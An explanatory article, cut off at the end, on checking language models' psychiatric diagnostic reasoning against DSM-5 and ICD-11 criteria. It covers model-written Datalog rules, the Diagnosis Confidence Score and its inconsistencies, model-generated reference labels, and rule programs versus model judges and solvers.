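Translating criteria by hand takes time and expertise, so Kim and Wang had language models do it. They asked the models to write Datalog rules based on the clinical manual for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The rules covered four mood disorders: bipolar I, bipolar II, single episode depressive disorder and recurrent depressive disorder. Each model received the text of the criteria, the names to use for symptoms and past episodes, and one example, a hand-written program for schizophrenia.

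Kim and Wang then ran the programs on 30 invented patients. Each patient was a short list of current symptoms with their durations in weeks, plus the number of past episodes of each kind. For comparison, the same models diagnosed the patients directly from these lists. The table gives the number of correct diagnoses. "Partly right" means a program returned the correct diagnosis together with a wrong one.

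| Model and release date | Direct, first 10 patients | Unreviewed program, first 10 | Direct, all 30 | Unreviewed program, all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9 | 7 | 22 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, May 2024 | 8 | 2, plus 2 partly right | 19 | 8, plus 4 partly right |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 9 |

On the first ten patients, every model did worse through its program than when asked directly. Over all 30, GPT-4o did equally well both ways, but the other two models still did much worse through their programs. GPT-4o's program ran as written, while the other two programs needed small syntax repairs first.

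GPT-4o wrote rules that recognized current mood episodes but didn't use them in its final rules for the disorders. ICD-11 describes these disorders in terms of a "history of" certain episodes, and the model interpreted this as past episodes only. All eight of the program's mistakes were among the 12 patients who had a current episode. For example, the program found no disorder in a patient who was having a first depressive episode. On a test set without current episodes, the program would have scored 100%.

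Gemini's program had the opposite fault and ignored past episodes. It made no diagnosis for a patient who had one past depressive episode and one past hypomanic episode, and therefore had bipolar II disorder. Kim and Wang suspect that the worked example caused this, since that program, for schizophrenia, did not use a patient's history. Gemini's program also diagnosed four patients with both bipolar I and bipolar II, although a patient cannot have both.

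Llama's program had no proper rules for recognizing episodes. It counted core and other symptoms alike and compared the total with an arbitrary threshold. As a result, it diagnosed bipolar I in 25 of the 30 patients. Nine of the 30 had bipolar I, so a program that gave everyone this diagnosis would also have got nine right.

Kim and Wang corrected GPT-4o's program, and the new version was right on all 30 patients. The corrections added 57 lines to the original 107 and removed 10. Making the program consider current episodes took 10 of the new lines. The other 47 dealt mainly with mixed episodes, in which manic and depressive symptoms occur together. GPT-4o's version had required a full manic episode and a full depressive episode, but ICD-11 gives mixed episodes their own symptom thresholds. Kim and Wang consider this the harder correction because it required clinical knowledge.

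The perfect score of 30 out of 30 shows that two programs from the same team agree, not that either agrees with clinicians. The reference diagnoses came from a Datalog program that Kim and Wang had written by hand, and they checked its results against the manual themselves. One patient had a single past depressive episode and about four weeks of delusions, disorganized behaviour and a feeling of being under outside control. The reference diagnosis was single episode depressive disorder, because the program covered only mood disorders. When asked directly, none of the three models gave a mood disorder diagnosis, and the study counted this as wrong. A clinician would probably be more concerned about a psychotic disorder than about the old depression.

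A more systematic set of patients would have exposed the main faults sooner. A patient may currently have no episode or one of four kinds. The patient may also have had zero, one or several depressive episodes in the past, with or without each of the other three kinds. That gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 120 cases. The 30 patients covered only 19 of these, and two further patients had two current episodes at once. A person could work out all 120 answers from the manual.

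These models are from 2024, and current models write much better code, so the scores are a poor guide to today's error rates. Newer systems also use models to draft code from clinical guidelines. These particular mistakes are still worth testing for, because a program can run without warning while leaving out half of the manual's criteria.

### Which version of the manual?

A program that was faithful to the manual in 2013 may not be faithful now. *Clinically Important changes to criteria sets in DSM-5-TR*, a supplement to a journal article, lists what changed by 2022, and several of the changes would alter code:

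| Disorder | Change | Effect on a program |
|---|---|---|
| Autism spectrum disorder | "The following" became "all of the following" for three social deficits | "Any" accepts 7 of the 8 combinations, "all" only 1 |
| MDD | The psychotic exclusion now separates schizoaffective disorder from depression on top of another psychotic disorder | Neither case is MDD, but the second may need an additional diagnosis |
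| Persistent depressive disorder | Past cyclothymic disorder, a long-lasting milder form of mood swings, no longer rules it out | The encoder has to delete an exclusion |
| Persistent depressive disorder | A patient who also meets the criteria for MDD during the two years receives both diagnoses | The program has to be able to return two diagnoses |

The autism criterion always meant "all", but the old wording allowed both readings, so a coder could follow the text carefully and still get it wrong. Another clarification helps show what "nearly every day" means. Some depressed patients also have a few manic symptoms, which the manual records as "mixed features". DSM-5-TR now requires these symptoms on the majority of days instead of nearly every day. The two phrases must therefore mean different things, which is a good argument against counting a depressive symptom present on only eight of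 14 days.

"DSM-5" is also too vague as a version label. Some of these changes appeared in the online manual between 2013 and 2022, and the American Psychiatric Association has posted further updates every September from 2022 to 2025. An encoder should record the date of the text behind each rule and keep the old tests. After an update, running the old and new programs on the same cases shows which results changed, and each changed result should correspond to a change in the manual. Diagnostic codes are best stored separately, because they can change while the criteria stay the same.

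The American Psychiatric Association is planning larger changes to the DSM. In January 2026, its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers on the next manual. The papers propose four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses with different levels of specificity and severity, and features that occur across many disorders. They also suggest the name *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, which the association's newspaper, Psychiatric News, treated as settled by May in *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026). According to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, the new manual will be an online "living document" that is easier to update, with no strict timeline. Frequent updates would make it more important to date each rule and to have repeatable tests. A diagnosis with several levels of specificity might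 also need a rule that can return more than true or false.

The association also restricts what others may do with the text. APA Publishing's *Permissions, Licensing, and Reprints* requires written permission for any use of DSM-5 content, commercial or not. The publisher considers licences for software and electronic health records, but does not allow the material in mobile apps or self-diagnosis tools. The American Psychiatric Association's *Terms of Use* forbid putting its publications into generative AI or other machine-learning tools without written permission. Anyone repeating Kim and Wang's procedure with the text of DSM-5 would therefore need the association's consent. Neither set of terms specifically mentions criteria rewritten as code.

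## How does the Diagnosis Confidence Score check a reasoning trace?

A person or a model has to work out what a reasoning trace claims before any DSM-5 rule can be applied to it. Yuan and colleagues published a method for this in November 2025. Their Diagnosis Confidence Score (DCS) combines two grades into a number from 0 to 1. The Knowledge Attribution Score (KAS) compares the trace's individual claims with stored medical knowledge. The Logic Consistency Score (LCS) grades whether the reasoning as a whole justifies the diagnosis under DSM-5.

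### The prompting method

Yuan and colleagues also designed a prompt, Evidence-Guided Diagnostic Reasoning (EGDR), to make models write better traces. They compared it with two common prompts. A direct prompt asks only for the diagnosis, while a chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to reason step by step but lets it choose the steps. EGDR prescribes five steps that alternate between extracting evidence from the conversation and reasoning about it under the DSM-5 criteria. The result is a structured diagnostic hypothesis.

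For the constructed patient, a trace of this kind would cite what she said about her sleep and match it to the insomnia item, then do the same for her other symptoms before counting them. A reader can then see which remark supports which symptom. But the prompt also steers the model towards making explicit claims about symptoms and criteria, which the DCS rewards. A higher score under EGDR could therefore come from better reasoning or just from a more suitable format.

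### Scoring the claims

The KAS comes from *ClaimVer* (2024), a system for checking general text against Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The system splits a text into separate claims and looks up related records in the graph. A language model then judges how the records bear on each claim, and the judgement determines the claim's points. Yuan and colleagues use the same scale:

| What the records do | Points |
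|---|---|
| Fully support the claim | 2 |
| Relate to the claim but don't settle it | 1 |
| Offer nothing relevant | 0 |
| Contradict the claim | −1 |

Each claim also gets a match score, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles the records. The score is a weighted average of two measures. The first is similarity of meaning, which a program estimates by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. The second is the overlap between the things that the claim and the records name, such as "insomnia". Yuan and colleagues set the weight of the first measure, called α (alpha), to 0.5, so both count equally.

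The program multiplies each claim's points by its match score and adds up the results. It then converts the total S into a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

KAS = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

A total of zero gives 0.5, and large positive totals give values close to 1. The formula does not divide by the number of claims, so a long trace can get a higher score than a short one of the same quality. The table below compares this formula with one that averages over the claims. Each claim in the table has a match score of 0.8, except those with no relevant records, which contribute nothing.

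| Claims in the trace | Total S | KAS from the total | KAS from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supported | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two supported | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Six supported | 9.6 | 0.9999 | 0.83 |
| Six supported, one contradicted | 8.8 | 0.9998 | 0.78 |
| Only claims with no relevant records | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One contradicted | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Suppose a trace correctly describes six symptoms of MDD and then states that a past hypomanic episode is compatible with the diagnosis. This claim contradicts DSM-5 and could cause a wrong diagnosis, yet it lowers the KAS by less than 0.0001. It would take twelve such contradictions to lower the score to 0.5. A trace containing only claims that the graph cannot support also gets 0.5, which looks like an average grade.

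The total also depends on how the text is split into claims. "Depressed mood and insomnia are symptoms of MDD" could count as one claim, which gives a KAS of 0.83, or as two, which gives 0.96. *ClaimVer* acknowledges that splitting is somewhat subjective. Its best model reproduced the exact wording of only 1,031 of 1,677 reference claims, although it labelled those claims well.

The printed formula in *ClaimVer* is a sum as well, but its worked examples fit an average. In one example with two claims about Crater Lake, the graph supports the first, with a match of 0.942, and contains nothing about the second. Averaging gives the published score of 0.72, whereas summing would give 0.87. The average cannot exceed 2, so averaging would limit KAS to 0.88. Half of the scores that Yuan and colleagues report lie between 0.94 and 0.98, so they used the sum.

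The Diagnosis Confidence Score also leaves out a safeguard from *ClaimVer*, which multiplies negative totals by three before applying the sigmoid so that false text lowers the score more than true text raises it. In *ClaimVer*'s example of a false claim about Southwest Airlines, this lowers the score from 0.28 to 0.06. The penalty wouldn't have changed the score in the hypomania example, because the six supported claims keep the total positive.

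A more basic limit is that the KAS compares claims with medical knowledge, not with facts about the patient. The graph can confirm that insomnia is a symptom of MDD, but not that this patient has it. If the model invented her insomnia, the claim could still earn full points.

### Scoring the logic

The LCS runs from 0 to 3 and covers the whole argument, including the symptom count and the core symptom for MDD. Yuan and colleagues describe the criteria as executable functions, but they prompt a language model to apply them. The model reads the trace and the rules and returns a grade, so it may miscount where a running program would not.

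In the four-symptom case study, the LCS was 0, and the reasons given were a missing core symptom and too few symptoms. The KAS was 0.582, only slightly above the score for a trace with no support. The DCS works as it should here, because a reviewer can see both the low total and which requirement the trace failed.

However, the scale has no level for a trace whose logic is correct but whose diagnosis is wrong. The constructed patient's trace fits this description if her unrecorded six days of elation were hypomania. A grader would have to either lower the score despite the sound logic or ignore the wrong diagnosis. Two graders could reasonably choose differently, and the LCS would then no longer measure consistency alone.

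### Combining the two grades

The final score is a weighted average, with the LCS divided by 3 to put it on the same scale as the KAS:

DCS = λ × KAS + (1 − λ) × LCS / 3

The weight λ (lambda) is 0.75 in the main method, so the claims count three times as much as the logic. The table shows how much this choice matters.

| Trace | KAS | LCS | DCS at λ = 0.75 | DCS at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
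| Many supported claims, failed logic | nearly 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| No supported claims, perfect logic | 0.5 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| The published case study | 0.582 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

At λ = 0.75, a trace that fails the logic check completely can score higher than one that passes it perfectly. A fluent argument for MDD from four symptoms could score 0.75 if it contained enough true statements about depression. In one of Yuan and colleagues' analyses, three-quarters of the traces scored above 0.82. A reader who knows this could still notice that 0.75 is low, but would be badly misled if they took it to mean "75% confidence".

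The LCS also matters more than its weight suggests. Because the sigmoid pushes most KAS values close to 1, the KAS contribution to the DCS varies by only about 0.03 across the middle half of the traces. The corresponding figure for the LCS is 0.075. The LCS therefore accounts for most of the difference between ordinary traces, while the KAS mainly adds a large, nearly constant amount.

Yuan and colleagues justify λ = 0.75 by its high average DCS, 0.846, and low variance. This is weak support because the score is meant to separate good reasoning from bad, and giving nearly every trace a high mark doesn't help it do that. It would be better to have clinicians grade a sample of traces and choose the λ whose scores best match their grades.

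An alternative to averaging two requirements is to insist that both are met. *MDDial* (Macherla, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a diagnostic system credit for a case only if its diagnosis is correct and its questions about symptoms were sufficiently relevant, so strength in one part cannot make up for failure in the other. DialoGPT, a small dialogue model, got 47.5% of the diagnoses right, but its reliability score was below 20% even at a moderate relevance threshold. The equivalent for the DCS would be to reject any trace that fails the logic check, whatever its KAS.

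### Numbers that do not fit the formula

Several of the published figures don't match the method as described. In the case study, the DCS is 0.291, exactly half of the KAS of 0.582. This is consistent with λ = 0.5, but the stated value is 0.75, which would give a DCS of 0.44.

The results at λ = 0 are odder, because the DCS is then just LCS / 3 and can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Yuan and colleagues report a lower quartile and median of 0.45 and an upper quartile of 0.75. Quartiles sometimes fall between two possible values, but since the lower quartile and the median are equal, about a quarter of the traces must have scored 0.45, which the four-level scale does not allow. The analysis probably used a different logic scale from the one in the paper.

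A third mismatch appears when α is 0 and the match score depends only on the overlap of named things. The median DCS is then 0.217. At λ = 0.75, a DCS below 0.375 requires a KAS below 0.5, which means that contradictions outweigh support. This would have to be true of more than half of the traces, yet the median KAS is 0.96 when α is 0.5. It is hard to see how the same formula could produce both figures.

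Because of these problems, another team could not reproduce the scores from the description alone. The problems don't show that the idea is wrong, and the averages for different values of λ do fit the formula. But the average DCS for the same traces rises from 0.35 to 0.88 as α goes from 0 to 1, so a DCS means little unless it is reported with its settings.

### The test on D4 and MDDial

Yuan and colleagues tested their method on 1,339 Chinese dialogues from the D4 dataset. To protect patients' privacy, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2022) built D4 from simulated consultations. They first collected 478 profiles from volunteers, who answered a chatbot's fixed questions about their mood, sleep and other symptoms. Trained workers then acted out consultations based on these profiles, 127 as patients and 74 as doctors. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists screened the dialogues, wrote symptom summaries,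 and rated the severity of depression and the risk of suicide. Only 30% of the 4,428 dialogues passed the quality checks.

The five models under test were two medical models, MedLlama and OpenBioLLM, and three general ones: DeepSeek's 7B chat model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them are well behind current models. These are some of the main results:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | DCS |
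|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | Direct | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| OpenBioLLM | EGDR | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| MedLlama | Chain-of-thought | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| MedLlama | EGDR | 0.68 | 0.77 |

OpenBioLLM's accuracy more than doubled, which is a large gain even for a weak model. MedLlama's DCS rose by 0.19, but its accuracy fell by 0.01. With EGDR, MedLlama also has a higher DCS than OpenBioLLM but a lower accuracy. MedLlama may have given better reasons for much the same answers, which a score for reasoning ought to reward. The prompt may also have cued it to include certain phrases. To tell these explanations apart, clinicians would have to grade the traces without knowing which prompt produced them. Either way, the DCS is a poor guide to how likely a diagnosis is to be correct, despite its name.

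Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best overall, and EGDR improved its accuracy by 8% on D4. Across the models, accuracy was generally higher for women and for people aged 18 to 35 than for smaller groups. Yuan and colleagues warn that a few errors can change the result for a group as small as the over-60s.

They also tested the prompt on MDDial, the dataset of Macherla and colleagues. Its English dialogues are templates filled in with structured records covering 12 diseases and 118 symptoms. The diseases are general medical ones, so the test evaluates the prompt but not the checking of DSM-5 rules. An advantage of the dataset is that each reference diagnosis comes from the underlying record. Gemini improved by 4%, half as much as on D4. If that means percentage points, the gain is about nine of the 235 test dialogues that Yuan and colleagues report.

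### Reference diagnoses from another model

The accuracy figures for D4 have a more serious weakness. The psychiatrists rated severity, which doesn't establish which DSM-5 disorder a person has. Yuan and colleagues instead used pseudo-labels, which are reference diagnoses assigned by a model, in this case GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. An accuracy of 0.76 therefore means that OpenBioLLM gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4o-mini on 76% of the dialogues.

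A model's agreement with the labelling model can be much higher or lower than its true accuracy. Suppose the two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of patients. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every patient, and the measured accuracy is 100%. If they never make a mistake on the same patient, it is 60%. If their mistakes are independent, it is 68%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The overlap was greater for more accurate models. Using one model's answers as the answer key made less accurate models look better than they were, because some of their mistakes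 matched the key. It made more accurate models look worse, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash is the model most likely to have been scored too low for this reason.

Pseudo-labels could also exaggerate the benefit of EGDR. If the prompt leads other models to apply DSM-5 more as GPT-4o-mini does, measured accuracy rises even if the diagnoses come no closer to a psychiatrist's. This would explain the smaller gain on MDDial, but the two datasets differ in too many ways for that to be good evidence.

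Such labels can be unreliable, as they were in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can calculate clinical scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts and ordinary scripts computed the answers, so the reference labels came from a process much like a rule check. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. The faulty labels made frontier models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were. A model trained on corrected labels also scored 13.5 percentage points higher on physician-labelled cases than one trained on the original labels.

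Label errors distort measured performance more when a diagnosis is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this for radiology in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, and the arithmetic is the same for psychiatry. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disorder, and a labelling model finds all 100 but also wrongly labels 10% of the others, 190 patients will be labelled positive. A perfect diagnostic model would identify the 100 real cases and appear to miss the other 90, so its measured sensitivity would be 53%. A test of whether models recognize bipolar II disorder among depressed patients could easily have this problem.

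Depression is common in D4, where the psychiatrists rated 68% of the dialogues as showing at least a mild episode, so the distortion goes the other way. If 70% of patients are depressed and the labelling model misses 10% of them, a perfect model appears to give false alarms for 19% of the patients labelled healthy.

D4 has another problem that better labels would not fix. Most of the people playing patients were not depressed, and Yao and colleagues say the acted text is not enough to classify depression. The models they trained to sort dialogues into four levels of severity reached F1 scores of only 0.45 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. With symptom summaries as input, the scores rose to between 0.66 and 0.72. These were small models from 2022, and current ones would probably do better. But the gap suggests that finding the symptoms in the conversation was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-4o-mini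 also had to find them before it could assign a diagnosis.

Shared mistakes limit how much a vote among several models can improve the labels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the same pattern for forecasts, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

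Expert review is more promising, and it need not cover every case. Ye and colleagues had five copies of a newer model recompute each MedCalc-Bench label without seeing the original, and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. Three physicians then reviewed 50 cases chosen from those where the old and new labels differed most. They agreed with the new label in 74% of these cases and with the old one in 20%, so even the new labels were wrong about a quarter of the time, though these cases were unusually contentious. Psychiatrists have already rated 430 of the D4 dialogues as controls, so a reviewer could start with any of these that GPT-4o-mini labelled as MDD.

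## Does it matter whether a model or a program applies the rules?

In Yuan and colleagues' method, a language model applies the DSM-5 rules when it grades the logic of a trace. If a program applied the rules instead, a model would still have to extract the claims from the trace, because a program can't interpret prose.

### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a model writes this about the constructed patient: "She has felt low for three weeks, sleeps badly, is always tired, can't concentrate and blames herself for everything. She has missed work. Nothing suggests bipolar disorder, so she has MDD." There are at least three ways to check this trace.

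A model judge reads the trace alongside the criteria and returns a verdict. It might accept "nothing suggests bipolar disorder" as addressing the exclusion, or reject it because nobody asked about past hypomania. Both verdicts are reasonable, and the same model may give either on different runs.

A model can also extract the findings and let a program like the Python one above apply the criteria. The vague sentence is still a problem, because the model has to either record past hypomania as absent or leave it blank. Once the findings are recorded, they determine the program's result.

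A model can also translate the whole trace into logic so that a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, can test each step. For example, five symptoms and some missed work do not imply that the patient was never hypomanic. The solver can show this by generating a possible case with all the recorded symptoms and a past hypomanic episode, which may well match this patient's history.

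| Arrangement | What is guaranteed | What can vary between runs | Where a model can still err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Nothing about the verdict | The verdict and the reasons for it | Reading the trace, counting symptoms, applying exclusions |
| Extraction and program | The same findings always give the same result | The findings | Reading the trace |
| Translation and solver | Each step that passes follows from the earlier ones, as translated | The translation, and therefore which steps pass | Translating facts, rules or claims |

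A program can apply a wrong rule as consistently as a right one, but a tester can look for the mistake by running the program on the 512 symptom combinations, and a corrected rule stays corrected. A model judge could pass all 512 cases and still fail one when its wording changes.

### Treatment guidelines as rules

The studies that compare having a model apply the rules with having a program do it cover general medicine or general reasoning problems, not DSM-5. The most direct comparison, *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), concerns lung cancer. Its system, MedDEx, chooses treatments by running clinical guidelines as code. MedDEx produces answers rather than checking another model's reasoning trace, but it divides the work between model and program as a rule check does.

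Each guideline becomes a "rule pack" with three parts. The first lists conditions that a model can look up in the patient's record, such as whether a surgeon has already removed the tumour. The second contains rules for working out further facts from these, such as the cancer's stage. The third is a decision graph whose branches lead to the treatments the guideline allows. For MDD, the equivalents would be the findings, the symptom count in a 14-day window, and the tests that lead to a diagnosis or rule it out.

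Two AI coding assistants, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the code. Lu and colleagues then audited its structure, compared it with the source documents, ran example cases from the guidelines and reviewed the code themselves. They did not change the code after the evaluation began. They acknowledge that these checks are not independent clinical validation.

In MedDEx, a language model fills in the conditions from the record. The program computes the stage and follows the graph until it reaches one or more permitted decisions, and the model then writes a treatment plan within those limits. For lung cancer, the program chooses among nine scenarios by testing their entry conditions in a fixed order. If the cancer has spread, for example, it first checks for a mutation that drives the tumour and then checks whether the disease has progressed since earlier treatment.

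Lu and colleagues gave the program and a language model the same patient information, including the correct stage, to isolate the effect of the program. The table shows how often each chose the scenario that matched the treating clinician's plan. Each row for the model adds something to the prompt or method in the row above.

| Who chose the scenario | All cases | Cancer that had spread |
|---|---|---|
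| Model, given a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
| With the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| With nine worked examples | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| With a vote over five answers | 36.1% | 12.5% |
| Program | 79.9% | 86.8% |

Even with the rules provided, the model scored 20 points lower than the program. With step-by-step reasoning, it chose the right broad group of scenarios as often as the program did, 94.2% of the time, but it often chose the wrong scenario within the group. A comparable mistake in psychiatry would be to recognize a mood disorder but confuse MDD with bipolar II disorder.

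These figures have two limitations. First, the study tested only small language models, with seven or eight billion parameters. Worked examples made their results worse, which is a sign of their weakness, and a frontier model would probably perform much closer to the program. Second, the reference scenarios came from a keyword search of clinicians' plans. Some of the program's apparent errors may therefore be cases where a clinician had good reason to depart from the guideline, or where the keyword search misclassified the plan.

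A program also helps more when the rules leave fewer options open. On MEGA-CDP, a benchmark of 7,458 cases based on 440 guidelines, MedDEx with Qwen3-8B scored 96.3 out of 100 for reaching the right conclusion, while the best method that left the decision to the same model scored 83.7. The reference answers came from the same decision trees as the rules, so a program given the right inputs would rarely be wrong. On MedGUIDE, which has 7,747 multiple-choice questions, MedDEx led by only 69.7% to 69.4%, because the rules could leave several options open and the model had to choose among them.

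MedAgents relies on extra reasoning by models instead of a program, with several copies of a model discussing each case as specialists. It needed an average of 20.5 model calls per MEGA-CDP case, compared with 2.3 for MedDEx, and scored lower, at 77.2.

Poor inputs can eliminate the program's advantage. MedDEx matched the clinician's scenario in 67.0% of cases when it determined the cancer stage itself. When Lu and colleagues kept the program but replaced its structured inputs with a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage, the match rate fell to 24.7%.

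### With a stronger model, the gap nearly closes

*GuideSkill* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with text using a much stronger model. Language models turned 3,938 clinical guidelines into 349 Python functions, one for each disease category. To diagnose a patient, a model proposes five candidates and extracts the facts each function needs. Each function then returns one of four levels of support, and the final score weights this result and the model's own ranking equally.

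Across four medical benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 47.7% accuracy when it answered directly, 48.3% with relevant guideline passages in its prompt, and 54.6% with the functions. Its accuracy rose to 57.0% after Cao and colleagues used solved cases to revise the functions and add new ones.

In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the same criteria as plain text and assigned the level of support itself. Its accuracy averaged 60.60% over five runs on 349 cases, compared with 60.94% for the Python functions. The Python functions had the same accuracy in every run, while the model's accuracy varied slightly, with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 percentage points on a single benchmark, even at a setting meant to minimize randomness.

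This near-tie is evidence that a good model can apply written criteria about as accurately as code. It is not conclusive, because the model's own ranking made up half of the final score in both versions and would have hidden some of the differences. The lack of variation in the code version shows only that the scoring was repeatable, and a model might still extract different facts each time. However, current models are stronger than Sonnet 4.6 and should seldom miscount five symptoms out of nine. The better reasons for using a program are that it is repeatable and that people can test and inspect it.

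Cao and colleagues also had a clinician review ten of the functions. The clinician found 95.2% of the original rules consistent with the guidelines, and accepted nine of the ten final functions with minor changes or none. In the tenth, the revision process had replaced a correct rule with a pattern specific to one patient. DSM-5 rules should not be revised in this way, because the criteria define the disorder, so a patient who doesn't fit them isn't evidence that they are wrong.

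GuideSkill also relies on the model to suggest the right candidates. In an analysis of 749 errors, the correct disease category was missing from the model's five candidates in 61% of cases, so no function could correct the diagnosis. A DSM-5 program can avoid this problem more easily because it can run the rules for every disorder it contains, whether or not a model has suggested them.

### Testing every step with a solver

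A program that looks only at the findings and the final diagnosis does not check the reasoning that connects them. A trace could list the right symptoms and reach the right diagnosis but wrongly classify fatigue as a core symptom. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model translates the trace into Prolog, a logic language related to Datalog, and a solver runs two tests on each step.

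One test checks whether all the statements so far can be true together. The other checks whether the new claim follows from the earlier statements. To do this, the solver assumes the claim is false and looks for a contradiction. If there is none, the claim does not follow, and the solver can produce a counterexample in which every earlier statement is true and the claim is false.

A step can also fail because the model translated it badly. To detect this, the model writes two Prolog programs. One translates the trace directly, and the other translates a stricter restatement in which the model spells out each step's hidden assumptions. The Self-Auditor component compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two programs. It reports a translation error if they differ widely, or if a failure disappears after a small rewrite that still fits the text, such as renaming a variable. The system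 treats the remaining failures as reasoning errors and reports which step failed and why.

The vague sentence about bipolar disorder might be translated directly as "she has had no hypomanic episode", or restated more strictly as "the record contains no evidence of a hypomanic episode". The two programs would disagree, and the Self-Auditor would probably report a translation error. But the ambiguity is in the trace itself and hides the fact that decides the diagnosis, so a clinician would want it reported as a fault in the reasoning.

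Agreement between the two programs is only moderate evidence that the translation is right, because the same model writes both and can misread a sentence the same way twice. The published results don't measure how often this happens. The share of translations that passed the Self-Auditor's checks rose from 53.4% before any of its feedback to 81.4% after several rounds. Translation errors fell from 20.1% to nearly zero, but these were syntax errors in the Prolog code, so a program with correct syntax and the wrong meaning would not have been counted.

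Cui and colleagues tested whether the system could separate sound traces, meaning those with a correct answer and no identifiable flaw, from all others. They used 240 hand-checked traces from mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The system's F1 score was 70.7 out of 100, and it did better on every dataset than a panel of judges that used the same underlying model. This result favours a solver over a judge, but the system still misclassified many traces.

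The method might work better on DSM-5 than on this mixed set of problems, because experts could write the criteria in logic once and test them, and the model would have to translate only the trace. The solver would be most useful for arguments about competing diagnoses, which can take several steps. For a simple symptom count, it adds little to an ordinary program.

### The case for a model judge

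People rarely describe their symptoms in the manual's vocabulary. A patient who says she has stopped answering her friends' messages and that her garden "can rot" may be describing a loss of interest. A program that searches for the phrase "loss of interest" would miss this, but a language model probably wouldn't. A model that judges the whole trace can also detect problems that a form has no field for, such as two paragraphs that contradict each other.

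There is some evidence that it matters whether a language model reads the unclear parts of a case. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system that matches patients' cases to guideline conditions. Its program marks each condition as supported, contradicted, both or unknown. Where an unknown condition could change the outcome, a language model reads the evidence and chooses one of the four values, and the program recalculates the result. Without the model's judgements, VerClin's score on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians' chats, fell by 8.65 points.

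The full VerClin system scored 74.4 on that benchmark, compared with 69.9 for a model that received relevant guideline passages as text. On HealthBench Hard, the scores were 50.4 and 45.7, and on part of a third benchmark, LLMEval-Med, the two methods tied. VerClin had an advantage in these comparisons because Fan and colleagues had corrected its rules using its failures on the same benchmarks. The system also gives a model the matching guidance and tells it to include that guidance in the final response, but no program checks that it does.

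A model can read the case without also applying the rules, which answers the argument for a judge. VerClin's model answers one narrow question at a time, and the program combines the answers. For DSM-5, such an answer might be "loss of interest: present, because she has stopped replying to friends". A clinician can easily dispute that answer, but would find it hard to know what to dispute in a judge's grade of 2 out of 3. A judge can still be useful as a second reader that looks for problems outside the rules, as long as it can't overrule the symptom count.

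This division leaves the model more to do in psychiatry than in cancer care. A program can compare a tumour's diameter with a threshold, but somebody has to decide whether a patient's distress is "clinically significant" before a program can use the answer.

### What a clinician can inspect

A model judge gives the clinician a verdict and an explanation. To find out whether the verdict is right, she has to compare the diagnostic model's reasoning trace with the criteria herself. The judge's explanation is itself a reasoning trace, so it raises the same doubts as the trace being checked.

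An extraction program can show a clinician each finding, the words it came from and the result of each condition. She can correct a finding, run the rules again and see whether the diagnosis changes. Lu and colleagues note that such separate records let a reader trace a wrong plan to the extracted facts, the computed stage, the chosen scenario or the final text. For the same computed cancer stages, a grading model also scored explanations based on the rules higher than the language model's own, at 70.8 versus 46.5 out of 100.

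A solver can show which step failed and give a counterexample, which is easy to understand when stated in plain language. The Prolog translation is harder to inspect because few clinicians can read Prolog. If a model translates it back into English, clinicians have to trust that translation too.

In the United States, the ability to inspect a recommendation can affect whether software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is exempt if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document that the US Food and Drug Administration reissued in January, recommends several ways to meet this criterion:

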